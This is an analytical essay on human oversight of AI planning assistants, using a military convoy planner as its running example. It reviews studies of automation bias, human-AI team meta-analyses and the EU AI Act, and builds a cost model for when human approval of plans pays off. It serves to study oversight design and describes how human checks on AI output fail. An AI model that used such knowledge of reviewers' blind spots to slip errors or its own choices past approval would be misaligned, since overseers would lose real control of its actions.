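Explanations seem to have helped more in an earlier experiment with plans. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, had 30 people judge plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. Unlike the exam answers, these plans can be checked by anyone who follows the steps and tracks where each ball ends up. When GPT-4o wrote the plans and half of them were wrong, people judged 76% correctly without an explanation and 88% with one, a statistically significant improvement.

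The researchers wrote these explanations by hand, and each one stated whether the plan was right. One example begins "This plan is wrong because" and names the missing steps. People with an explanation read this verdict before accepting or rejecting the plan, while people without one had to decide before they learned the outcome. The comparison therefore does not establish that explanations help when people can check the plan. Surprisingly, people who were given the answer still misjudged 12% of the plans.

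Before any explanation, people did better with robot plans (76%) than with exam answers (54%). The ability to check the plans may explain this difference, although the tasks and participants also differed. It can't explain the improvement from 76% to 88%. To find out whether explanations work better for checkable plans, researchers would need to show people explanations written by a language model, including some that defend wrong plans, with and without the means to check the plans.

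Chen and colleagues also let people choose a step from which GPT-4o would rewrite the plan. With this option, people judged 69% of the plans correctly, and their trust in the planner averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale, against 3.85 for the planner they could not correct. Neither the difference in accuracy nor the difference in trust was statistically significant. The effect of corrections on both is still worth testing with operators, because someone who has asked for one correction may assume that the new plan has no other faults.

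Professionals can accept wrong advice even when they can inspect the evidence. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of second opinions from language models, cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### When checking takes work

People may be able to check advice and still decide that it isn't worth the effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this by showing 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. With each table, the workers saw a figure "according to the AI" and were asked whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the figures themselves, so they controlled every error.

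Half of the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to find and type the right one. The extra work made people object less often, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Beck and colleagues present the missed errors as a warning, but overall accuracy was slightly higher among the workers who had to type corrections, 68% against 66%, and a fuller analysis found no difference. Making people more reluctant to object is harmful only if a missed error does more harm than a needless objection, as it usually does for a convoy.

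The kind of error mattered much more than the typing. Workers caught 82% of the errors in which a figure had a wrong digit and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Comparing two numbers is easier than applying a definition, which a reader must first understand.

An officer reviewing the convoy plan would probably show the same pattern. If the assistant wrote 6.2 hours instead of 2.6, the officer would probably notice. If the risk model counted only destroyed vehicles as failures and the officer also meant late arrivals, every number would look right. This is discouraging for human approval, because software can also catch miscopied digits but tends to miss errors of meaning.

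Beck and colleagues offered half of the workers a bonus of 75 pence if they finished among the most accurate tenth, but those workers did no better than the others. It also made little difference whether the aid's first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect. Workers spent almost the same time on incorrect suggestions (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds), so the errors did not generally slow them down.

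Attitudes to AI had a clearer effect. Among the workers who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who were sceptical of AI judged more accurately than those who liked it because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. An organisation may therefore get less careful reviewers if the people who volunteer to review its plans are those most enthusiastic about the assistant.

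### When time is short

A dispatcher whose aircraft is covering eight miles a minute can't check everything, so time pressure should make wrong advice more dangerous. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found in *Stuck on Suggestions* that it did, though not by making mistakes more frequent. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with suggestions from an image-analysis program, which was not a language model. Half of the estimates in each round had a time limit.

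The suggestions improved performance overall and offset some of the damage from time pressure. But bad suggestions led experts to abandon correct estimates at a rate of about 7%. This did not happen more often under a time limit, but when it happened under one, the final estimate was further from the truth.

The experts gave the program's suggestion nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, and more weight when they had to hurry. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because averaging two estimates is sensible if they are equally good and independent. It becomes a problem when the suggestion is much worse than the expert's own estimate and the expert has no time to find out.

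How this applies to an operator depends on the form of the decision. Someone who sets a safety margin in kilometres can drift a little or a long way towards a bad suggestion, as the pathologists did. An officer choosing between routes A and B either switches or doesn't, so the relevant measure is how often people make bad switches, which the time limit did not increase. Rosbach and colleagues also cite one experiment in which time pressure made people rely more on automation and another in which it made them rely less.

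### When the advice looks well supported

Citations let a reader check an answer, but they also make it look more reliable. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested both effects with CORA, an assistant that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and uses the language model Llama 4 Scout to write answers with links to its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each source supported it, and answered again.

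The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The danger was in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

Following the sources was reasonable. When most raters thought a source supported CORA's answer, that answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% on the other questions. Following the sources failed in the minority of cases where a wrong answer came with a convincing source.

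The experiment can't prove that the sources changed the physicians' minds, because physicians who had already begun to doubt their own answers may have read the sources more generously. The sample is also small, so the true share of physicians who would keep a right answer against a wrong one that seemed supported could be anywhere from 17% to 53%. Even so, the gap between 8 of 23 and 23 of 25 is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

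The same problem could affect a plan that lists its sources. If the convoy report correctly attributes the driving times to the road database, the officer may feel reassured about the whole plan, including a risk limit that the assistant guessed, even though the database supports only the driving times.

Telling operators that an adviser has passed many tests can have a similar effect. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets saw each picture for seven or ten seconds and gave an answer. They then received advice, which the researchers had scripted but presented as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

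Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing (8.5% of the time against 4.6%). Whether they thought the advice came from AI or from a person made little difference. The testing label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the extra trust was not well calibrated in the experiment, though Kahn and colleagues regard it as such. Outside the laboratory, trusting a tested system is sensible, but only if the claim about testing is true and the tests resembled the task at hand.

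Language models also write fluently, which could make their errors more convincing than those of older aids. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern but notes that the studies it identified did not test it directly. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raise trust, which gives the concern some indirect support.

### How much expertise helps

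Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of about the same age, all with some university education. In the easier rounds, where everyone could see enough of the aircraft to identify it, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimates are 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

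Military training may not explain the gap between the cadets and the public, because the groups differed in other ways. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, barely better than chance, and so had little to lose by accepting advice. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment that included practice scores, so skill at the task may not explain all of it. But the public took the test in 2022, across nine countries, and the cadets took it in 2025. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it, which may have selected the more careful ones.

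Knowledge of AI did not explain the difference either, since people within the two groups who knew more about AI or had used it more were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Two randomised trials examine physicians who already have training in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares the effects of flawed and error-free recommendations when physicians may choose whether to use them. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, names ChatGPT-4o as the model. Its successor, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a prompt to be careful helps 72 such physicians. Randomising the advice avoids the uncertainty about cause in the CORA experiment. But since every participant has the training, neither trial can measure how much it protects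 them.

Experience in the job itself seems to help, though less than one would hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

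| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the program's suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms. The experiment doesn't show whether the ten correct suggestions at the start had made them less careful, because every radiologist saw them. Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists also relied less on the program if they had more experience or more confidence in their unaided estimates. Those who felt more confident while using the program relied on it more, so an operator's confidence in a finished plan is weak evidence that they checked it.

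### Evidence that experts resist bad advice

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, make the best case against assuming that professionals accept whatever a computer suggests. They count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant training but gave them tasks unlike their own work. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did realistic work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

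This pattern should make planners wary of applying results from online workers to dispatchers. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people with nothing at stake don't bother to review the advice. But experts doing their own work also know more about it, so the survey can't show whether motivation or ability to check explains the pattern. Beck and colleagues gave online workers a small stake by offering a bonus, but it did not improve their judgements. This favours ability as the explanation, though a larger bonus might have had more effect.

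The survey compares the studies' conclusions rather than pooling their results to estimate how strong the bias is. Its figures contain some slips, as the list of nine studies includes one twice and the breakdown by participant type adds up to ten. A study that finds no bias may have been too small to detect it. The radiologists remain a clear counterexample, because they were specialists rating the kind of image they read at work.

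*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a large trial in which pathologists used an image-analysis model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the pathologists adopted its error in 12 of those 120, a low rate of 10%. Including those 12, they lost accuracy in 32 observations, or 0.6% of the total. That figure is much more reassuring than 10%, but it is low partly because the model made few errors for them to adopt.

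The choice of denominator makes a similar difference with CORA. Wrong advice led physicians to abandon a right answer in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%. But physicians had a right answer and then received wrong advice in only 48 decisions, and they abandoned the right answer in 35% of those. An organisation needs the first figure to decide whether to buy an assistant, and the second to judge whether human approval will catch the assistant's errors.

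Only three of the experiments in the table used a language model. The percentages are not directly comparable because the tasks and ways of counting differ.

| Study | Who judged | Source of the advice | Result when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | High-school graduates | Language model | Accepted 47% to 58% of wrong answers |
| Chen and colleagues | Online participants | Language model | Misjudged 24% of plans, right and wrong together |
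| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians | Language model | Gave up 35% of their right answers |
| Beck and colleagues | Online workers | Scripted "AI" | Missed 18% of digit errors and 69% of rule errors |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and young adults | Scripted "AI" | Switched to the wrong answer in 8% and 18% of trials |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists | Scripted "AI" | Rated 55% to 80% of images wrongly |
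| Rosbach and colleagues | Pathology experts | Image-analysis program | Abandoned correct estimates at a rate of about 7% |
| Lung pathology trial | Pathologists | Image-analysis program | Adopted 10% of the model's errors |

Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which doctors received material from a language-model chatbot before seeing real patients. A program built to distinguish their clinical notes from those of doctors without the chatbot did little better than chance, so the doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot's text in bulk. The trial did not plant errors in the chatbot's material, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught one.

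None of these participants was running a power grid, a nuclear plant, an air traffic sector or an emergency operations centre. Most of the professionals were doctors, who typically judged one case at a time. A grid operator watches a system for hours, and each decision affects the next, so applying the medical percentages to a control room is extrapolation. Smith and colleagues tested thirty airline pilots, whose work is much closer to an operator's, but the advice came from a route solver that could not generate arguments for its plan.

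### Good advice that people reject

An operator can also do harm by overruling an assistant that is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Their measure of this problem is doubtful, however. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they follow bad. They say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But each person had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easy trials with AI advice, and 702 members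 of the public about 1,560. The analysis includes 516 and 1,592, too many for the trials in which the person and the AI agreed to have been removed. The figures therefore seem to count many people as rejecting advice when they had already given the right answer and kept it.

Better evidence comes from tests in which the advice is known to be good. Chen and colleagues' conventional solver produced only correct plans, and people still rejected 12% of them. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, one suggested figure was right, but workers had to know two ways of counting emissions from electricity to recognise this, and only 21% accepted it. People who can't check advice sometimes defer to it, but they also reject right answers that look wrong, much as several of Smith and colleagues' pilots rejected the sensible western route because of some turbulence near the end.

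In medicine, unused advice may do more harm than bad advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. These scores don't show whether the physicians saw good answers and rejected them or never asked the questions that would have produced them. *AI Consilium* cites two later randomised trials, from 2025 and 2026, in which language models improved physicians' performance, but physicians with a model again did not reliably beat the model alone.

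The CORA experiment allows a more exact accounting, because Chanda and colleagues recorded each physician's answer before and after the advice. In 171 decisions the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. Physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 of these and kept their own wrong answer in 61. In another six decisions they gave up a right answer although CORA agreed with it. Against that, they resisted CORA's errors 31 times. Their published counts add up as follows:

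```
errors if physicians had always accepted CORA's answer     92
errors prevented by resisting wrong advice               − 31
errors added by not using right advice                   + 67
errors that the physicians actually made                  128
```

Accepting every answer would have given 87.5% accuracy, compared with the 82.6% the physicians achieved using their judgement. This comparison treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are. The physicians' judgement added about twice as many errors as it prevented, so on these questions it was worth having only if the average prevented error would have done more than about twice as much harm as the average added one. In the convoy, rejecting a bad plan might save a truck and its crew, while rejecting a good one might cause a 36-minute delay. The officer's judgement could then be worth having even if the officer was wrong more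 often than the assistant.

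## Deciding which plans a person must approve

As with the physicians who used CORA, whether an officer should approve every convoy plan depends on which errors the review prevents, which it adds, and how much harm each kind does. Most arguments about approval are claims about a few quantities, such as how many wrong plans the officer would catch. Writing those quantities down shows what must be true for each argument to hold.

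### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose that a share p of the assistant's plans are wrong and that each wrong plan costs W if it goes ahead. A reviewer catches a share h of the wrong plans but also rejects a share f of the good ones, at a cost of O each. Every review costs c in time and delay. If catching an error fully repairs it, the average loss per plan is:

```
without review:   p × W
with review:      p × (1 − h) × W  +  (1 − p) × f × O  +  c
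```

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that review pays when

```
p × h × W  >  (1 − p) × f × O  +  c
```

In an example with 1,000 plans, 3% are wrong. The loss is 100 for each wrong plan, 2 for each needless rejection and 0.5 for each review. The reviewer rejects 5% of the good plans.

| | Reviewer catches 60% | Reviewer catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans caught, out of 30 | 18 | 3 |
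| Loss avoided | 1,800 | 300 |
| Cost of rejecting 48.5 good plans | 97 | 97 |
| Cost of 1,000 reviews | 500 | 500 |
| Net result | gain of 1,203 | loss of 297 |

The reviewer breaks even by catching about 20% of the wrong plans, because the costs of 597 are about a fifth of the 3,000 that all thirty wrong plans would cost.

The assumption that a caught error is fully repaired matters a lot. An operator who rejects a plan needs another one, and the replacement can be wrong too. If replacements are wrong with probability q, each catch saves less and each needless rejection risks a new error. The gain of 1,203 then becomes

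```
1,203 − q × (18 + 48.5) × 100
```

At q = 10%, the gain is 538. When q is above 18%, review does more harm than good, even though the reviewer still catches most of the errors. Some operators may be well above 18%, since in a US Air Force experiment only 48% of the plans people wrote were workable, compared with 97% for software. An operator who rejects a plan should therefore usually ask the solver for another instead of improvising one.

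### What the operator knows and the assistant doesn't

A reviewer who has information the assistant lacks can catch errors that no software would find. The drivers who edited the Mars route had pictures that Claude had not seen. An officer might hear from a returning driver that a bridge on route B is damaged, an hour before anyone updates the road database.

Requiring approval because a person may know something the assistant doesn't makes sense only if that information exists and reaches the reviewer. A night-shift planner who sees only the same database as the assistant has no information to add. Even an experienced operator may lack current knowledge if they aren't following events. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that industrial plant operators who ran a process by hand would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.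 Someone who stops other work to approve a single plan hasn't had that time to learn the current situation.

When the assistant repeatedly lacks the same information, the organisation should supply it, and each gap closed this way slightly weakens the case for approval. But nobody can list in advance everything that will matter, and what a driver says in conversation reaches the assistant only if someone records it. The assistant could also ask, "Has anything changed on these roads today?" before it plans, which would collect much of the same knowledge with less effort than a full review.

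### Goals that nobody wrote down

Operators also consider goals that the formal problem leaves out or weights wrongly. Smith and colleagues' pilots disagreed about a choice near Dallas that no solver could have settled without a weight for extra distance from the storm. A person who approves the plan can supply that weight by accepting or refusing it.

Bainbridge called checking a computer's decisions "an impossible task" for the operator. Engineers install the computer because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is deciding well. She asked how people whose judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions could know which ones to accept. The computer also weighs more factors, and faster, than a person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

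She is right about calculations. No officer can rerun 10,000 simulated trips in their head, so their approval does very little to guarantee the arithmetic. A conflict between goals is different because the only question is whether the plan is acceptable. An officer can decide that saving 36 minutes isn't worth an extra 4.5 percentage points of risk without redoing the solver's calculations.

However, two officers may judge such a trade-off differently, and one officer may judge it differently when tired. An organisation that wants the same answer every time should write a rule for the trade-off and let the solver apply it. Approval is most useful for conflicts too rare or unusual for a written rule, and then only if the officer sees the alternative.

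### Do people and machines make different mistakes?

A second opinion helps most when it errs on different cases from the first. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than either alone because people and models made systematically different errors, which partly cancelled out. But pooling several diagnoses differs from asking one person to approve a finished plan, because the plan can influence the reviewer's judgement.

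People and models may also make the same errors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that both may rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. An officer and a risk model that both learned from last year's convoy reports will underestimate a new kind of ambush.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence against human review. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it uses Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

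The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team's experiments, which used the same set-up for different tasks, show both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
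| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, while people who are poor at it can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject. Bainbridge described this problem, but it arises only when the machine is better at the task than the person.

A much larger update of the analysis still finds a shortfall. *Confirmation bias* (2025) had given some reason to think it was disappearing, noting that the original analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. For the update, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171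 results in 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the shortfall to −0.20.

AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the update. A model from another company agreed with 83% of the agents' decisions about which papers to include based on the full text, and it found no errors in the averages, spreads or sample sizes for 30 papers. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that different models may make similar errors. This is also a reason to be careful about having one model check another's plans.

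These results are relevant to approval because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis. But human approval can still be defended. The results compare the person and AI together with whichever is better alone, and an organisation may not know which that is until it has tested both. The experiments also mostly count errors without weighing how serious they are. Vaccaro and colleagues say that even when the AI is more accurate on average, people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very damaging errors, which is the case where W is high and O is low.

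How people and AI share the work may matter too. In the update, combinations did better when each handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031), but Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and didn't correct for multiple comparisons. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance. Still, the finding supports having the operator set the goals and the solver find the route, rather than having both judge the whole plan.

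*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) provides the data needed to estimate real values of h and f. In seven medical studies, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The rates below come from the published counts.

| Study | AI alone correct | Final decision correct | AI errors corrected (h) | Right AI answers overruled (f) |
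|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% |
| Heart traces | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% |
| Spine X-rays | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% |

In four of the seven studies, the final decisions were worse than the AI's own answers. Campagner and colleagues attribute this to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but the counts fit that explanation poorly. The radiologists who read knee scans corrected 66% of their AI's errors, but they were still less accurate than the AI because they also overruled a fifth of its right answers. The endoscopists in the colorectal study improved on their AI even though they corrected only 42% of its errors.

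If every error did equal harm, the clinicians' review would therefore have reduced total harm in three of the seven studies. If missing an AI error did 1.7 times as much harm as overruling a right answer, review would have reduced total harm in all seven, ignoring the clinicians' time. For a convoy, the ratio could be far higher. But five of the studies used a simulated AI, and every clinician had formed an opinion before seeing its answer. An officer who starts from the assistant's plan may correct fewer errors. The large gain on spine X-rays also calls for some caution, because seven orthopaedists reading 12 images would make 84 decisions, but the published counts add up to 288.

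### Someone to answer for the plan

Some people want a human to approve plans so that someone can be held responsible for them, a reason that has little to do with accuracy. If a convoy drives into an ambush, the families of the dead will want to know who decided to send it that way. Software can't give an inquiry the kind of explanation that matters to them, and nobody can punish it.

This argument assumes that the person who answers for the plan could have changed it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often take the blame for the failures of automated systems they barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft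 stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

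Elish describes a similar case, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's original automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief nevertheless suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

A few famous accidents can't show how often operators are blamed for a machine's failure, and Elish describes one in which they weren't. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the public blamed the machine and its manufacturer, because the technicians had no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned. Her cases also involve people who had to take over or react within minutes, whereas a convoy officer may have an hour to study a plan. But requiring approval could make misplaced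 blame more likely, because a signature suggests that the officer understood the plan, even if they had thirty seconds to read it and the error was in a part of the risk model that they couldn't see.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. People mostly can't do the oversight that the policies expect of them, and the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms because a human is supposedly watching, which lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him on a practical cause of poor oversight, which is that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. In the calculation, hurrying reviewers lowers c but probably also lowers h.

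Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight works, and the public would review that case before the agency adopted the algorithm. He wrote about government decisions, and public review would suit few military plans. But the demand for evidence applies anywhere, because an organisation that can't estimate how often its reviewers catch flawed plans doesn't know whether their approval protects anyone.

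Accountability doesn't require approval of every plan. A captain remains responsible for a flight while the autopilot makes thousands of small adjustments that nobody approves. An organisation can hold an officer responsible for the limits they set and the manager responsible for choosing the assistant. If it wants the officer to answer for individual plans, it should give them enough time, the relevant information and the freedom to refuse. It should also keep a record of what the assistant displayed, so an inquiry can separate the officer's mistakes from the designer's.

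### Keeping skills for the day the system fails

When the assistant breaks down, somebody has to plan the convoy without it, and Bainbridge explained why that person may no longer be able to. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. The operators of her time had learned to run their plants by hand, and she worried that the next generation would lack that experience. She also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

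Approving plans would keep an operator's planning skills in practice only if it used those skills, and it probably uses few of them. An officer who reads "route B, 1.5% risk" and clicks to approve it hasn't compared roads or estimated driving times. Bainbridge similarly observed that operators required to keep a log to hold their attention can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Officers planning convoys could similarly plan some low-risk trips themselves before seeing the assistant's plan. Comparing the two plans would also show how good the officers' own plans are, which is q in the calculation. The need to preserve skills is therefore a good reason for regular practice but a weak reason to require human approval of every plan.

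### What changes as models improve

Better models make fewer errors, so each review has less to catch. With the other numbers unchanged, the reviewer must catch at least this share of wrong plans to break even:

| Share of plans that are wrong | A wrong plan costs 100 | A wrong plan costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20% | 2% |
| 1% | 60% | 6% |
| 0.5% | impossible | 12% |
| 0.1% | impossible | 60% |

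At an error rate of 0.5%, reviewing the plans with less expensive errors would cost more than it saved, even if the reviewer caught every error. A mediocre reviewer would still save more than they cost on plans where an error is ten times as expensive.

The catch rate is unlikely to stay the same, though. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring effectively once a system had worked well for a long time. At an error rate of 0.1%, someone who reviews 20 plans a day will see a wrong one about once every 50 working days. Most of the remaining errors may also be errors of meaning, which are harder to spot.

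As AI improves, it also becomes better than people at more tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that when a decision has a checkable answer and the AI is already stronger, human involvement has repeatedly made results worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration. This conclusion rests largely on the 2024 meta-analysis, but the update is consistent with it.

The stakes may rise as models improve, because an organisation that trusts its assistant will give it bigger jobs. If the error rate falls from 3% to 1% but a wrong plan now costs 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even catch rate falls from 20% to 6%, which makes review easier to justify. Better models are a reason to stop reviewing routine plans, but they don't by themselves remove the case for reviewing the most dangerous ones.

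### Approving every plan, some plans or none in advance

The stakes usually differ from plan to plan. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 plans are major, with a loss of 820 from an error, and the other 900 are minor, with a loss of 20. The average loss from an error is still 100, so reviewing every plan gives the same results as before.

| Plans reviewed | Reviewer catches 60% | Reviewer catches 10% |
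|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | gain of 1,203 | loss of 297 |
| Only the 100 major plans | gain of 1,416 | gain of 186 |

Reviewing only the major plans is better in both cases, even before counting the benefit of having more time for each one. With a poor reviewer, reviewing every plan results in a loss, but reviewing only the major ones results in a gain.

Selective review works only if the system sends the right plans to the reviewer. If the assistant miscopies route A's risk as 0.6%, the plan falls below a 2% threshold and nobody reviews it. With the good reviewer, reviewing every plan becomes the better policy once more than about one in seven of the wrong major plans misses review in this way. So the trigger for review shouldn't depend only on the calculated risk. It can also include facts the assistant is less likely to get wrong, such as how many people are travelling, whether the action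 is irreversible, or whether the assistant guessed a limit the officer didn't state.

Supervision with a power to stop avoids the wait for approval but lets some of the harm happen first. If stopping a wrong plan still prevents a share r of the loss, and the two arrangements are otherwise equal, approval is better as long as the wait costs less per plan than

```
p × h × (1 − r) × W
```

With the earlier numbers (a 60% catch rate and r = 50%), that comes to 0.9. If the loss from waiting is greater, supervision is better. If stopping prevents the entire loss, there is no reason to wait.

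Supervising a system is usually harder for an operator than reviewing its plans. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do this kind of monitoring. A request for approval at least gives the operator a definite moment to pay attention. Her objection therefore weakens the case for supervision more than the case for approval, unless the system detects when a plan is going wrong and alerts the operator.

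A reasonable allocation by time and reversibility would look like this:

| Time before the plan must start | If the operator can undo the harm | If nobody can undo the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Approval above a threshold | Approval of every plan |
| Minutes | Supervision with a power to stop | Approval, with a safe fallback if nobody answers |
| Seconds | Automatic action and a later audit | Automatic action under rules that people approved in advance |

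A Mars drive belongs in the top right because the drivers have time to review the plan, and the signal delay makes the power to stop the drive almost useless. Isolating a server during a cyberattack belongs in the middle of the left column. Ransomware spreads while the planner waits, and an operator can reconnect the server later, but wiping the server would need approval.

The assistant needs a fallback for when the operator doesn't answer. The convoy can stay put, but a dispatcher's assistant needs an agreed default, such as the route that stays farthest from bad weather.

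Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds. She wrote that if engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process at all. Her answer is still better than giving a person a decision they have no time to make.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most general legal duty of oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* summary, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, with measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Under *Article 14*, overseers must be able to interpret a system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias.

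None of this creates a general duty to approve each plan. An assistant could comply either by waiting for the operator's approval or by letting the operator interrupt it. But for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the article normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the law for focusing on AI providers, because design and the context of use also cause automation bias. Skitka found that explaining the bias left omission errors unchanged, which gives some support to that criticism. A provider could meet the law's awareness requirement with a good manual even if an operator still had to approve forty plans an hour.

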